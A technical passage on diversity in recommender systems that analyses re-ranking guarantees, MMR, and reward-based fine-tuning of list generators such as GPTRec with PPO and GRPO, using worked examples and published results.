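Even the better algorithm needs a proper metric, and the usual cosine distance between genre labels is not one. In one example, the task is to choose the two films that maximize total relevance plus $w$ times their cosine distance. Film A is a comedy-horror with relevance 1.0, film B is a comedy with relevance 0.9, and film C is a horror film with relevance 0.9.

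| Pair | Relevance | Distance | Total at $w=1$ | Total at $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, or A and C | 1.9 | 0.29 | 2.19 | 4.83 |
| B and C | 1.8 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 11.80 |

Greedy selection starts with A, the most relevant film, and then has to add a film that shares a genre with it. MMR and the algorithm that halves the relevance gain make the same choice. This selection achieves 78% of the best total at $w = 1$ and 41% at $w = 10$.

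The second figure is below one half, but it does not contradict the theorem. The direct distance from B to C is 1, and the detour through A is only $0.29 + 0.29 = 0.59$, so the triangle inequality fails. Abbasi Zadeh and Ghadiri (2015), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Semi-metric Spaces*, extended the proof to such distances. They take a number $a \ge 1$ such that

$$d(u,v) \le a\,\big(d(v,w) + d(w,u)\big)$$

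for all triples of items (here $w$ is an item, not the weight) and show that the algorithm reaches at least $1/(2a)$ of the best value. For the three films $a$ is $1/0.586 \approx 1.71$ and the guarantee is 0.29. The greedy pair approaches exactly this share as the weight on distance grows, so the bound cannot be improved here. Cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one, and it follows that $a$ never exceeds 2. Whatever the catalogue, the guarantee is at least one quarter.

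One remedy is to use the angle between the genre vectors as the distance, since the angle is a metric. If a right angle counts as 1, A is 0.5 away from each of the other films, and greedy selection scores 6.9 out of 11.8 at $w = 10$, or 58%.

Another remedy, local search, keeps cosine distance but can replace items already chosen. It starts from any list and swaps one item for another as long as this raises the total. In the example, swapping A for C gives the best pair in one step. *Local Search for Max-Sum Diversification* (Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Zenklusen, 2016) proves that, when relevance is additive, such a search can reach $1 - 4/K$ of the best value, minus an arbitrarily small error. The distance must be of "negative type". *Max-sum diversity via convex programming* (Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Zenklusen, 2015) explains that this means its square root behaves like straight-line distance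 between points in space, and that cosine distance meets the condition. The bound guarantees nothing for two items, 60% of the best value for ten and 92% for fifty, before subtracting the error.

For short lists these percentages are far from "close to optimal", but they are worst cases. On small problems, an operator can measure the actual gap by scoring every possible set and comparing the best one with the greedy rule's choice. Twenty candidates, for example, give only 184,756 possible sets of ten.

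### Errors that no bound covers

All these results assume that the relevance scores are correct. Suppose the user dislikes comedies and the true relevance of film B is 0.1, not 0.9. At $w = 1$, the pair B and C has the highest total by the model's scores, but its true total is 2.0, while the true total of A and C is 2.19. A perfect search would therefore have made the recommendation worse by choosing B and C.

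The percentages also depend on where the relevance scale starts. Adding 10 to every film's relevance changes none of the choices above, but it raises the greedy pair from 78% to 97% of the best total. A guarantee is therefore informative only if zero relevance has a clear meaning, as it does for probabilities. Raw network outputs have no such zero point and can be negative, which the theorems do not allow.

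The bounds compare only lists that the re-ranker could have built, so they don't cover items missing from the candidates. If retrieval delivers 500 dramas, no re-ranker can add a comedy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) make this point about the video platform Kuaishou in *Contextual Distillation Model for Diversified Recommendation*, and explain that MMR and DPPs are usually confined to the final stage because they require so much computation. They estimate that choosing $K$ items from $N$ candidates takes around $K^2 N$ steps. MMR needs fewer if the program stores each candidate's highest similarity to the items already picked, because each new pick then requires only one new comparison per candidate. Li, Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict which items MMR would select and added its output to the scores at an earlier stage, where there are more candidates.

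The theorems concern sets, but users see ordered lists. The one-half guarantee still holds for NDCG plus summed distances if the distance is a metric, because NDCG has diminishing returns when each chosen set is put in its best order, by descending relevance. The expected NDCG is then a weighted sum of the relevance of the best item, the combined relevance of the best two, and so on, and each of these terms has diminishing returns.

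The guarantee no longer holds when order affects the diversity term, as in the rule that penalises neighbouring videos of the same category, or when an item's value depends on what the user has just seen. A few such objectives have their own guarantees. Abboud and colleagues studied a ranking objective that gives credit for each topic once the list has enough items about it, with more credit the earlier this happens. They proved that an algorithm can come within any chosen margin of the best ranking, but its running time grows so steeply as the margin shrinks that the result is only of theoretical interest.

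### Changing the goal without retraining

Re-ranking is popular because it is fast and easy to adjust. Choosing ten items from 500 with MMR takes fewer than 5,000 similarity comparisons. An operator can change the weight on diversity and see the effect on the next request, use different weights for different users, or ban a combination of items. By contrast, Petrov and Macdonald had to fine-tune a separate model for each weight, which took hours even after they sped up the process.

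Srinivas and colleagues show that improving this last step can increase the time users spend on a service. Meta's existing system for short videos scored about a hundred candidates separately, adjusted the scores for variety and other rules, and picked about ten greedily. They kept the greedy selection but added a small network that re-estimates how likely the user is to watch, like, share or skip a candidate, given the videos already on the list. In a seven-day test with 1.5% of Instagram Reels users, time spent rose by 1.14%. On Facebook Video, time spent rose by 0.72%, while video views fell by 0.52%.

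The Instagram lists also became more varied. The longest run of videos on one topic shrank by 4.0–4.7%, and videos from creators the user already knew became 6.2% less common. The share of videos less than 72 hours old fell slightly.

A second Instagram test measured the effects of changing the search and the objective separately. Greedy search keeps one partial list. Keeping six in parallel with the same objective raised likes by 0.74% and reshares by 1.21%, but time spent rose by only 0.05%, which was not statistically significant. Another version also kept six lists, but it weighted each video by the probability that the user would reach it and used a formula to estimate the value of the unfilled positions. It raised time spent by 0.69% over the greedy version, so greedy search was not the main limitation for time spent. The paper calls the weighted version "RL-based", although no model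 in it learns from rewards.

The greedy version added about 10% to the original ranking model's computing, and each Instagram request took about 7% longer. The operator can switch back to the old system by changing settings, and the service does so automatically for any request that would take too long.

### Re-rankers that learn from a reward

Re-ranking and reward-based training can also be combined. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, trained a re-ranker that writes out its list item by item, choosing only from the candidates that earlier stages deliver. The reward comes from a second network, which learns from logged lists how users respond to a whole page:

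$$r(u,L) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{user } u \text{ reaches position } t) \times \text{value of the item at } t$$

The network predicts the probability that the user leaves at each position. If this probability is 10% at every position, the user reaches the third item with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The value is a weighted combination of predictions for several responses, such as watch time, likes, follows and comments, and the operator sets the weights. Since the network takes the whole list as input, its estimate for one item can depend on the other items.

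Training has two stages. The re-ranker first learns to reproduce the logged lists, so it starts out ranking much like the system that produced them. In the second stage, Yan and Li collect a pool of lists for each request: the logged list, samples from the re-ranker, and lists from other re-ranking methods. The reward model scores each list. The program subtracts the pool's average reward from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and converts the results into target probabilities. The re-ranker learns to match these probabilities, while a second loss term trains it to rank the lists in order of reward.

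With this standardisation, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 10, 20 and 30, so the scale of the reward model does not matter. But in a pool of nearly equal lists, small errors in the reward model count as much as large real differences do in other pools.

On KuaiRand, Kuaishou's short-video log, imitation alone gave an NDCG of 0.8305, and imitation followed by training on rewards gave 0.8551. Training on rewards from a random start, without imitation, gave 0.8369. Most of the improvement came from using the reward model to score lists. When Yan and Li used it only to pick the best of a fixed set of orderings, NDCG was already 0.8523. Training the re-ranker on the rewards added 0.0028 and removed the need to run the reward model for every request.

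Yan and Li tested ReAlign only on old logs, where the higher NDCG is evidence that it orders items better by recorded engagement. They did not measure diversity, so the result does not show whether the lists are more varied. Like MMR, the re-ranker depends on earlier stages for its candidates.

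## Fine-tuning a list generator against a measured reward

GPTRec picks every item on its list from the whole catalogue, with no candidate stage in which an earlier model could leave items out. Petrov and Macdonald train it in two stages. GPTRec first learns to imitate the lists of an ordinary recommender. It then generates its own lists, a program computes the target metric for each one, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO makes the choices behind high-scoring lists more likely.

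### The partial list as part of the state

In reinforcement learning, a policy observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The designer chooses what counts as a state and an action, and Petrov sorts earlier recommenders by this choice.

In many of them, the state is the user's history and the action is a single item. The system then recommends the items with the highest action probabilities, which is again the Top-K strategy. SMORL, a 2022 method that Petrov considers the closest to GPTRec, includes diversity and novelty in its reward. But it gives a western the same score whether or not another western is already on the list.

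Other methods treat the whole list, or slate, as one action. This accounts for how items combine, but there are too many possible lists for a policy to score them all, so these methods need good lists to learn from or a shortcut that narrows the search.

GPTRec keeps single items as actions and adds the unfinished list to the state. Its policy is

$$\pi(g_i \mid h, g_1, \dots, g_{i-1})$$

where $h$ is the user's history and $g_i$ is the item at position $i$. A list of ten films takes ten choices among 3,416 films, and each choice can depend on the earlier ones.

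When GPTRec serves a user, it takes the most probable item at each position and does not change it later. This is greedy selection, as in MMR, but training also credits an early pick with the rewards of later positions. If a greedy re-ranker starts with a comedy-horror film, there may be no very different film left to pair with it. A trained policy can learn to start with the comedy instead, although no theorem guarantees that it will.

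Petrov also criticises how Top-K models compute scores. SASRec turns a user's history into one vector and gives higher scores to items whose vectors point in a similar direction. On a two-dimensional map of SASRec's film vectors, horror films, westerns and documentaries lie in separate regions, and no point is close to all three. The map overstates the problem, because a vector with many dimensions can point partly towards all three genres and give each fairly high scores. But similar films still have similar vectors, so the second western scores almost as high as the first. GPTRec computes a new vector after every pick, so it can lower the scores of other westerns once the list has one.

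The network has the architecture of the language model GPT-2, but with only three Transformer layers and none of GPT-2's trained weights. Its input is the history, a separator symbol and the items recommended so far. The separator lets the network distinguish recommended films from films the user has watched. Position numbers run backwards from the separator through the history, so the latest interaction always has number 1. Recommended items have their own range of numbers, starting above the maximum history length. An item's number therefore stays the same while the list grows.

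### Imitating a teacher

An untrained policy would almost never earn the accuracy part of the reward. A random list of ten films from MovieLens-1M contains the recorded next film about once in 342 attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens choices that the policy already sometimes makes, so it needs to start from a better policy.

An ordinary next-item model does not provide one, since other models besides SASRec also lose accuracy when they build a list item by item. The table gives Petrov's figures for the change in NDCG@10 when each model switches from Top-K to Next-K. Steam-2M is a log of 2.2 million interactions with the 1,000 most popular games on Steam.

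| Model | What it learned to predict | MovieLens-1M | Steam-2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | next item | −33.7% | −16.4% |
| BERT4Rec | masked items | −19.2% | −20.4% |
| GPTRec-Shifting | next item | −26.0% | −18.1% |
| GPTRec | a teacher's lists | −3.9% | 0.0% |

GPTRec-Shifting has the same GPT-2 architecture as GPTRec but uses ordinary next-item training, so the architecture cannot explain why GPTRec still performs well under Next-K. Petrov's explanation is that the last items in the input influence the next prediction most. Under Next-K, those items are the model's own recommendations, so a poor second pick distorts every later one.

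In the imitation stage, the teacher ranks the catalogue for every training history, and its top items form a list. GPTRec then learns to reproduce this list item by item, using the same supervised loss that would apply to ideal lists if they were available. If the first three items on the list are dramas, GPTRec learns to add the teacher's fourth choice for that user, whereas a next-item model would predict what the user would watch after watching those three dramas.

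The first teacher was a Markov chain, a very simple model that Petrov and Macdonald could train in a few seconds. It counts how often item $v$ appears somewhere after item $u$ in the training histories and scores $v$ by

$$s(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 0.6^{\,j} \log p(v \mid h_{n-j+1})$$

The latest item in the history has a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.36, and so on. Suppose film X follows the user's latest film with a probability of 0.04 and the previous one with a probability of 0.01, while film Y follows them with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03. With natural logarithms, X scores −3.59 and Y scores −3.61, so the teacher ranks X slightly higher.

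On MovieLens-1M, GPTRec reached an NDCG@10 of 0.164 after imitation alone, against 0.162 for BERT4Rec, and its first recommendation was correct 30% more often. Petrov and Macdonald did not report the accuracy of the chain it imitated, so it is unclear how much GPTRec improved on its teacher. MovieLens may also favour such a simple teacher, since the order of its ratings largely reflects the order in which the website presented films.

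On Steam-2M, the student model taught by the Markov chain reached an NDCG@10 of only 0.055, compared with BERT4Rec's 0.092. Petrov and Macdonald therefore used BERT4Rec as the teacher for this dataset, and the student's score rose to 0.091.

Imitation training also transfers the teacher's bias toward popular items. On MovieLens-1M, the imitation-trained GPTRec had an nPCOUNT@10 of 0.447, well above BERT4Rec's 0.322. Fine-tuning to reduce popularity bias therefore started from a model that was more biased than the BERT4Rec baseline.

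### A reward for every position

Once GPTRec can generate sensible lists, the second stage needs a reward. The target metric $R$ belongs to the whole list, and a designer could simply pay it out after the last item and give every earlier position zero. Petrov and Macdonald split it into parts that the program can compute as soon as each item is in place. For accuracy plus diversity, the reward at position $i$ is

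$$r_i = \frac{y_i}{\log_2(i+1)} + \frac{w}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<i} d(g_i, g_j)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if $g_i$ is the recorded next item and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the cosine distance between genre labels, and $w$ is the weight on diversity. Each pair of items contributes once, when the later item joins the list, so the rewards add up to NDCG plus $w$ times ILD.

The re-ranking example used the comedy-horror film A, the comedy B and the horror film C. Here, A is the recorded next film, $w = 1$, and GPTRec generates the list B, A, C.

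- Film B is not the recorded film and has no predecessors, so its reward is 0.
- Film A is a hit in second place, worth $1/\log_2 3 \approx 0.631$. Its distance to B is 0.293, and dividing by $3 \times 2$ adds 0.049. The reward is 0.680.
- Film C is at distance 1 from B and 0.293 from A. The reward is $1.293/6 \approx 0.216$.

The list as a whole earns about 0.895. If GPTRec had put A first, the total would have been 1.264.

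The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. With base 2, a hit in first place is worth 1, as in NDCG. With the natural logarithm, it would be worth 1.44, so the same $w$ would give diversity less relative weight.

For popularity, the second term is $-w$ times the item's frequency in the training data. It doesn't depend on any other item, so it can be given as soon as the item is chosen. Petrov and Macdonald prefer such early rewards because they leave the policy less planning to learn. A metric that makes sense only for the finished list can still serve as a reward at the last position. It has to be computable, but it doesn't have to change smoothly with the model's parameters.

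### From rewards to advantages

During fine-tuning, GPTRec picks each item at random according to the model's probabilities, so it also generates lists it would not normally recommend. PPO then adjusts those probabilities using the advantage, which measures whether a choice turned out better or worse than expected. Raising the probability of every choice that earned a positive reward would work poorly, because nearly every list earns some reward for diversity.

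The expectation comes from a second network, the value model. It starts as a copy of the imitation-trained Transformer, with a new output layer that produces a single number in place of item probabilities. For a history and a partial list, $V(h, g_1, \dots, g_i)$ predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the rewards that actually followed. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the squared error, which would make the value model as inaccurate as possible. Petrov's thesis repeats it, but it is presumably a misprint.)

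The calculation first finds the surprise at each position,

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V(h, g_1, \dots, g_i) - V(h, g_1, \dots, g_{i-1})$$

and then adds up the surprises from that position onwards:

$$A_i = \delta_i + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{i+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{i+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much later prediction errors affect the credit assigned to earlier choices.

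Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the value model predicts a total of 0.70 before the first pick, 0.60 after B, and 0.20 after B and A. No reward remains after C.

| Position | Film | Reward | Predicted before | Predicted after | Surprise $\delta_i$ | Advantage $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | A | 0.680 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 3 | C | 0.216 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

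The first pick, B, earned nothing and lowered the prediction by 0.10, so on its own it was a mistake. The next pick went much better than predicted, and half of that difference is added to B's advantage, making it slightly positive. With $\lambda = 0$, B's advantage would be −0.10, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would be about 0.20. High values of $\lambda$ let the model learn that a modest first pick leads to a better list, but they also credit B for luck at later positions.

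### Limiting each update

The simplest update would raise the probability of each choice in proportion to its advantage and then discard the list. Generating lists is slow, so using each one for several updates would save time. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated updates on the same data often ruin the policy by changing it too much.

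Their remedy compares the current probability of a choice with its probability when the policy made that choice:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi(g_i \mid h, g_1, \dots, g_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(g_i \mid h, g_1, \dots, g_{i-1})}$$

PPO then maximises the sum over all positions of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.

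Suppose GPTRec had a 20% chance of choosing A after B, the advantage is 0.29, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. After a few updates the probability is 23%, so the ratio is 1.15 and the term is 0.33. The term still grows with the probability, so the next update raises the probability further. At 26% the ratio is 1.3, and PPO uses the smaller of $1.3 \times 0.29 = 0.38$ and $1.2 \times 0.29 = 0.35$. The smaller value stays the same if the probability changes slightly, so this sample no longer raises the probability once it passes 24%, although other lists can.

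Taking the minimum matters when updates have moved a list's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a list's advantage was −0.29, but updates on other lists have raised its probability to 26%. The unclipped value is then −0.38 and the clipped value is −0.35. PPO uses the lower value, −0.38, which still depends on the probability and so pushes it down, whereas clipping alone would have removed this correction.

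Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on one task.

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of clipping. Samples beyond the limit contribute nothing to learning. And when a choice has a negative advantage, the push to make it less likely grows in proportion to the ratio, with no upper bound, so a few such choices can dominate an update. GPTRec may be more exposed to both problems than a system that trains on fresh lists, because its lists wait in a cache and the policy may have changed considerably by the time the optimiser first uses them.

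### GRPO and the group average

A value model as large as the policy roughly doubles the number of parameters to train. The increase hardly matters for GPTRec, which has only three layers, but it does for language models with billions of parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematical problems, also points out that a text usually gets a reward only at its last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for all the earlier tokens.

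The paper's alternative is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the expectation. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of output $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and every token in the output gets this same value. The ratio and the clipping work as in PPO.

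Suppose GRPO trains GPTRec and samples four lists of the three films for one user. The genre distances are the same in any order, so the lists differ only in the position of the hit.

| List | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.264 | 1.7 |
| B, A, C | 0.895 | −0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.895 | −0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.764 | −1.0 |

The mean is 0.955 and the standard deviation 0.187. In the list B, A, C, the choice of A in second place now has a negative advantage, although A was the best film to pick after B. GRPO compares finished lists, so the weak opening also lowers the advantage for A. With many samples such errors tend to average out, because A in second place also appears in lists with other openings and endings, but the network needs more lists to learn the same thing. PPO gave this choice an advantage of 0.29, and an accurate value model would always make it positive here.

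Some methods divide the credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each step of a solution and gives each token the sum of the standardised rewards from the following steps. This version outperformed the one with a single score per solution. In recommendation, *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) describes Rank-GRPO, a method for conversational recommenders that assigns credit to rank positions rather than to the whole output.

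GRPO is now widely used in generative recommenders, but most of these systems apply it to single items. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to generate an item's semantic ID, first by supervised training on purchase histories and then with GRPO. Each group consists of 16 items for one user. The basic reward is 1 for the recorded next item and 0 for all others, and *MiniOneRec* adds a penalty for wrong items that the model ranked highly.

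With a group of four items and only the basic reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The recorded item therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each. All codes of an item share its advantage (*More Than a Score*, 2026).

Kong and colleagues found that random sampling often returned the same item several times, because a trained recommender concentrates its probability on a few entries in a closed catalogue. They switched to beam search, which always returns different items. This made training more accurate and needed about a third fewer samples than drawing extra items and discarding duplicates. But because beam search favours the most probable items, the group's average reward is no longer an estimate of the policy's average reward.

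### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far a probability moves while the policy trains on one set of outputs. These small changes can add up over thousands of updates, and Petrov and Macdonald fine-tuned for 64,000 updates. The KL penalty, also used in InstructGPT, limits the total drift from a fixed reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty that instead measured the distance from the policy before the latest update, so it was a substitute for clipping. The best variant of their penalty averaged 0.74 on their robotics tasks.

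With PPO, language-model developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the token. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so that it does not complicate the advantages, and adds it to the training loss in a different form:

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right)$$

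*DeepSeekMath* uses $\beta = 0.04$. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the first form gives a penalty of 0.028 and the second gives 0.008. If the policy has halved the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the first form gives a bonus of 0.028 and the second gives a penalty of 0.012. Both forms measure the same divergence when averaged over many samples from the policy, but the second is never negative.

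GPTRec's training mostly follows InstructGPT, but its published loss has no KL term. The loss consists of the value model's squared error and the clipped objective. Petrov and Macdonald also left out PPO's optional entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over more items, because it brought no improvement in early experiments.

GPTRec has no reward model whose errors it could exploit, which is a reasonable argument for omitting the KL penalty. But the reward counts only one item per user as relevant, while the teacher's probabilities also distinguish a plausible film that the user happened not to watch next from one that hardly anyone with this history would want. A KL penalty would keep some of that information by discouraging the policy from adding films to which the imitation-trained model gave very low probability. With no penalty, the policy can replace any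 film other than the hit with a less plausible one without lowering its reward. Petrov and Macdonald report no experiment with a KL term, so its effect on GPTRec is unknown.

Later recommenders differ in whether they use the KL penalty. Kong and colleagues include it, as do *More Than a Score* and *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026). The last of these also adds the supervised loss to each update, so the model keeps training on the recorded item while it learns from rewards. Zheng and colleagues write the GRPO loss without a KL term. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a language model to solve mathematical problems with tools, omits the term to encourage exploration.

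### Time, memory and catalogue size

Next-K generation is slow because the network has to run once per item, and each run must wait for the previous one to finish. A Top-K model runs once for the whole list. On Petrov and Macdonald's hardware, GPTRec took about 300 milliseconds per list, which they consider fast enough for many uses.

Training is slowed more, since PPO constantly needs new lists. When generation and optimisation took turns, the GPU was idle much of the time and fine-tuning one model could take up to a week. Petrov and Macdonald therefore split the work into parallel processes. Several generators produce lists on CPUs, using the latest saved policy, and store them in the cache. An optimiser draws lists from the cache and updates the policy and the value model on the GPU. A validator keeps testing the newest policy and saves the best one. Fine-tuning then took a few hours.

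The validator covers only 128 users. At a hit rate of 0.29, about 37 of them have their recorded film in the top ten, and the standard error of the hit rate is 0.04. Small differences in accuracy between saved versions are therefore mostly noise. Intra-list distance is easier to measure precisely because it varies less from user to user.

Petrov and Macdonald restricted their experiments to catalogues of fewer than 4,000 items. Each process holds its own copy of the model, which stores a vector of 256 numbers for every item. At four bytes per number, the vectors for a billion videos would take up about a terabyte per copy. They argue that a few thousand items are enough for single-brand shops or for news sites, where only recent articles matter. They also argue that InstructGPT shows the method can work with far larger models.

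Petrov sees semantic IDs and similar codes as the way to handle larger catalogues. If each item is identified by three codes of 256 values each, the network stores 768 code vectors however many items there are. Generating a list of ten items then takes thirty steps instead of ten, although each step chooses among only 256 codes. This format allows only 16.8 million combinations, so a larger catalogue would need a fourth code or several products per ID, although Kong and colleagues describe the format as sufficient for hundreds of millions of products.

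Semantic IDs have made it practical to fine-tune recommenders for large catalogues against a reward, but the resulting models usually leave the partial list out of the state. MiniOneRec generates each item from the user's history alone, and its final list is the items that beam search ranks highest, as in a Top-K model. Kong and colleagues report better "candidate diversity", but they measure it as the share of distinct items in a training group, which beam search brings to 100% even if all 16 items are nearly identical products.

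## Results when the reward is diversity or low popularity

Petrov and Macdonald fine-tuned GPTRec for accuracy alone, for accuracy plus diversity, and for accuracy with a penalty for popular items. They used MovieLens-1M and Steam-2M, which has 201,963 users, and tested every model on each user's last recorded interaction, without showing the resulting lists to users.

Fine-tuning for accuracy alone raised NDCG@10 by only 2.6% on MovieLens and 0.4% on Steam, and neither change is statistically significant. The model had already learned accuracy from the log during the imitation stage, so the reward added little. Petrov and Macdonald advise operators who only want accuracy to stop after that stage.

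Rewarding diversity or low popularity changed the recommendation lists a great deal. The table shows two weights for each goal. The diversity weights are 0.2 and 1 on MovieLens, and 1 and 3 on Steam. The popularity weights are 3 and 6 on both datasets.

| Model | MovieLens NDCG@10 | ILD@10 | nPCOUNT@10 | Steam NDCG@10 | ILD@10 | nPCOUNT@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 0.162 | 0.275 | 0.322 | 0.092 | 0.315 | 0.497 |
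| GPTRec, imitation only | 0.164 | 0.280 | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.315 | 0.504 |
| Diversity, lower weight | 0.150 | 0.362 | 0.521 | 0.084 | 0.364 | 0.483 |
| Diversity, higher weight | 0.127 | 0.435 | 0.502 | 0.070 | 0.421 | 0.474 |
| Low popularity, lower weight | 0.167 | 0.277 | 0.394 | 0.088 | 0.314 | 0.336 |
| Low popularity, higher weight | 0.139 | 0.265 | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.318 | 0.105 |

### What the lists gained and lost

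At the higher diversity weight on MovieLens, ILD rose from 0.280 to 0.435 and NDCG@10 fell 22%, from 0.164 to 0.127. The printed formula caps ILD at 0.5, so the average distance between two films on a list went from 0.56 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves little room for more diversity of this kind. On Steam, the higher weight raised ILD by a third and lowered NDCG by 23%.

Almost all of the loss in accuracy on MovieLens came from the lower positions. GPTRec's first recommendation was the recorded film for about 8% of users both before and after fine-tuning, but the share of users whose film appeared in positions two to ten halved, from 19.0% to 9.5%. This fits the reward, which directly credits the first film only for accuracy because there are no earlier films for it to differ from.

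Rewarding diversity also made popular films more dominant in the MovieLens lists, raising nPCOUNT from 0.447 to 0.521 at the lower weight. A likely reason is that the safest guess in a genre the user rarely watches is its best-known film, although Petrov and Macdonald did not test this. On Steam, however, popularity bias fell slightly. They also did not combine diversity and low popularity in one reward, so it is unclear how much rewarding both would reduce accuracy.

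The effect of the popularity penalty varied by dataset and weight. On Steam, a weight of 3 cut nPCOUNT by a third and NDCG by only 3%, which looks like a good trade-off. Doubling the weight cut nPCOUNT by 79% but also cut NDCG by 38%. On MovieLens, a weight of 3 did not reduce accuracy. However, GPTRec had inherited extra popularity bias from its teacher, compared with BERT4Rec, and the penalty removed less than half of that excess.

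### The comparison with re-ranking

Petrov and Macdonald compared these trade-offs with those of BERT4Rec, re-ranking its recommendations with MMR for diversity and greedy popularity re-ranking for popularity, and varying the weight in each. GPTRec offered the better trade-off in three of the four cases. At equal ILD on Steam, for example, its NDCG@10 was 10% higher than that of BERT4Rec with MMR. In the fourth case, popularity on Steam, the two were indistinguishable.

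The paper's best-known figure is easy to misread. Its abstract reports an 8.8% improvement in NDCG over BERT4Rec together with 8.6% less popularity bias. The comparison is with re-ranked BERT4Rec on MovieLens, which had an NDCG@10 of 0.127 and an nPCOUNT of 0.189, against 0.139 and 0.174 for GPTRec. Without re-ranking, BERT4Rec's NDCG@10 was 0.162, so the fine-tuned GPTRec was 14% less accurate than the ordinary model. (The percentages also use the wrong base. The re-ranked score is 8.8% below GPTRec's, which makes GPTRec's gain nearly 10%, and GPTRec's popularity bias is 8% lower.)

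A second difficulty is that GPTRec and the re-ranked BERT4Rec start from different relevance estimates, in addition to differing in the use of a reward. For popularity, re-ranking can easily find the best list for given scores, so a large lead over it is more likely to come from better scores or better weighting than from better search.

The results fit this explanation. GPTRec had a lead on popularity on MovieLens, where it learned from a Markov chain, which has different information about which film follows which. It had no such lead on Steam, where it learned from BERT4Rec itself. A direct test would apply the same re-rankers to the imitation-trained GPTRec. Petrov and Macdonald could have done this, since they ran GPTRec as a Top-K model in another experiment.

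For diversity, Petrov and Macdonald compared GPTRec with MMR, a heuristic that can fall far short of the best possible ILD. They did not test any re-rankers that have guarantees for this kind of objective. Beating MMR therefore doesn't show that GPTRec's lists are close to the best possible.

### Did fine-tuning find the best lists?

PPO isn't guaranteed to find a near-optimal model here either, and in at least one published result it missed a better model. At a weight of 1, the training objective is NDCG plus ILD. On Steam, the model trained for this objective scored $0.0837 + 0.3636 = 0.447$ on the test users, while the model trained with a weight of 3 scored $0.0699 + 0.4205 = 0.490$ on the same objective.

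A better policy for a weight of 1 therefore existed, with the same architecture and starting point, but PPO found it only when the weight was 3. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because there were about 200,000 test users. The unclear base of the logarithm in the reward cannot explain it either, because the two totals still differ with natural logarithms (0.484 and 0.521).

On MovieLens, the model trained for the objective with a weight of 0.2 also scored lower on it (0.222) than the model trained for accuracy alone (0.226). With 6,040 users, this difference is small enough to be noise, but the model trained for the objective should have scored higher.

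The weight in the reward is therefore a poor guide to the trade-off that training will produce. An operator who values NDCG and ILD equally would have done better on Steam to train with a weight of 3, but could only have found that out by training several models and comparing them.

### Earlier rewards for variety across the catalogue

Before GPTRec, Stamenkovic, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning for diversity in *Choosing the Best of Both Worlds*. Their method, SMORL, adds three outputs to an ordinary sequential recommender. The outputs estimate the long-run rewards for accuracy, diversity and novelty, respectively, of recommending an item next. Training combines the three estimates with fixed weights.

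Research on SMORL measures diversity differently from GPTRec, using Coverage@K, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one of the test lists. A gain in coverage is not evidence of higher ILD, because a service could have high coverage while giving every user ten near-identical items, as long as different users get different ones.

*Multi-Objective Personalization for Recommender Systems* (Wang, 2026) compares SMORL with several alternatives, including SQN, a method of the same kind that rewards only accuracy. RC15 and RetailRocket are logs from online shops, and LFM-1b is a log of music listening.

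| Model | RC15 NDCG@10 | Coverage@10 | RetailRocket NDCG@10 | Coverage@10 | LFM-1b NDCG@10 | Coverage@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.260 | 0.605 | 0.211 | 0.630 | 0.239 | 0.662 |
| SQN | 0.263 | 0.519 | 0.228 | 0.549 | 0.241 | 0.645 |
| SMORL | 0.265 | 0.651 | 0.248 | 0.667 | 0.241 | 0.605 |
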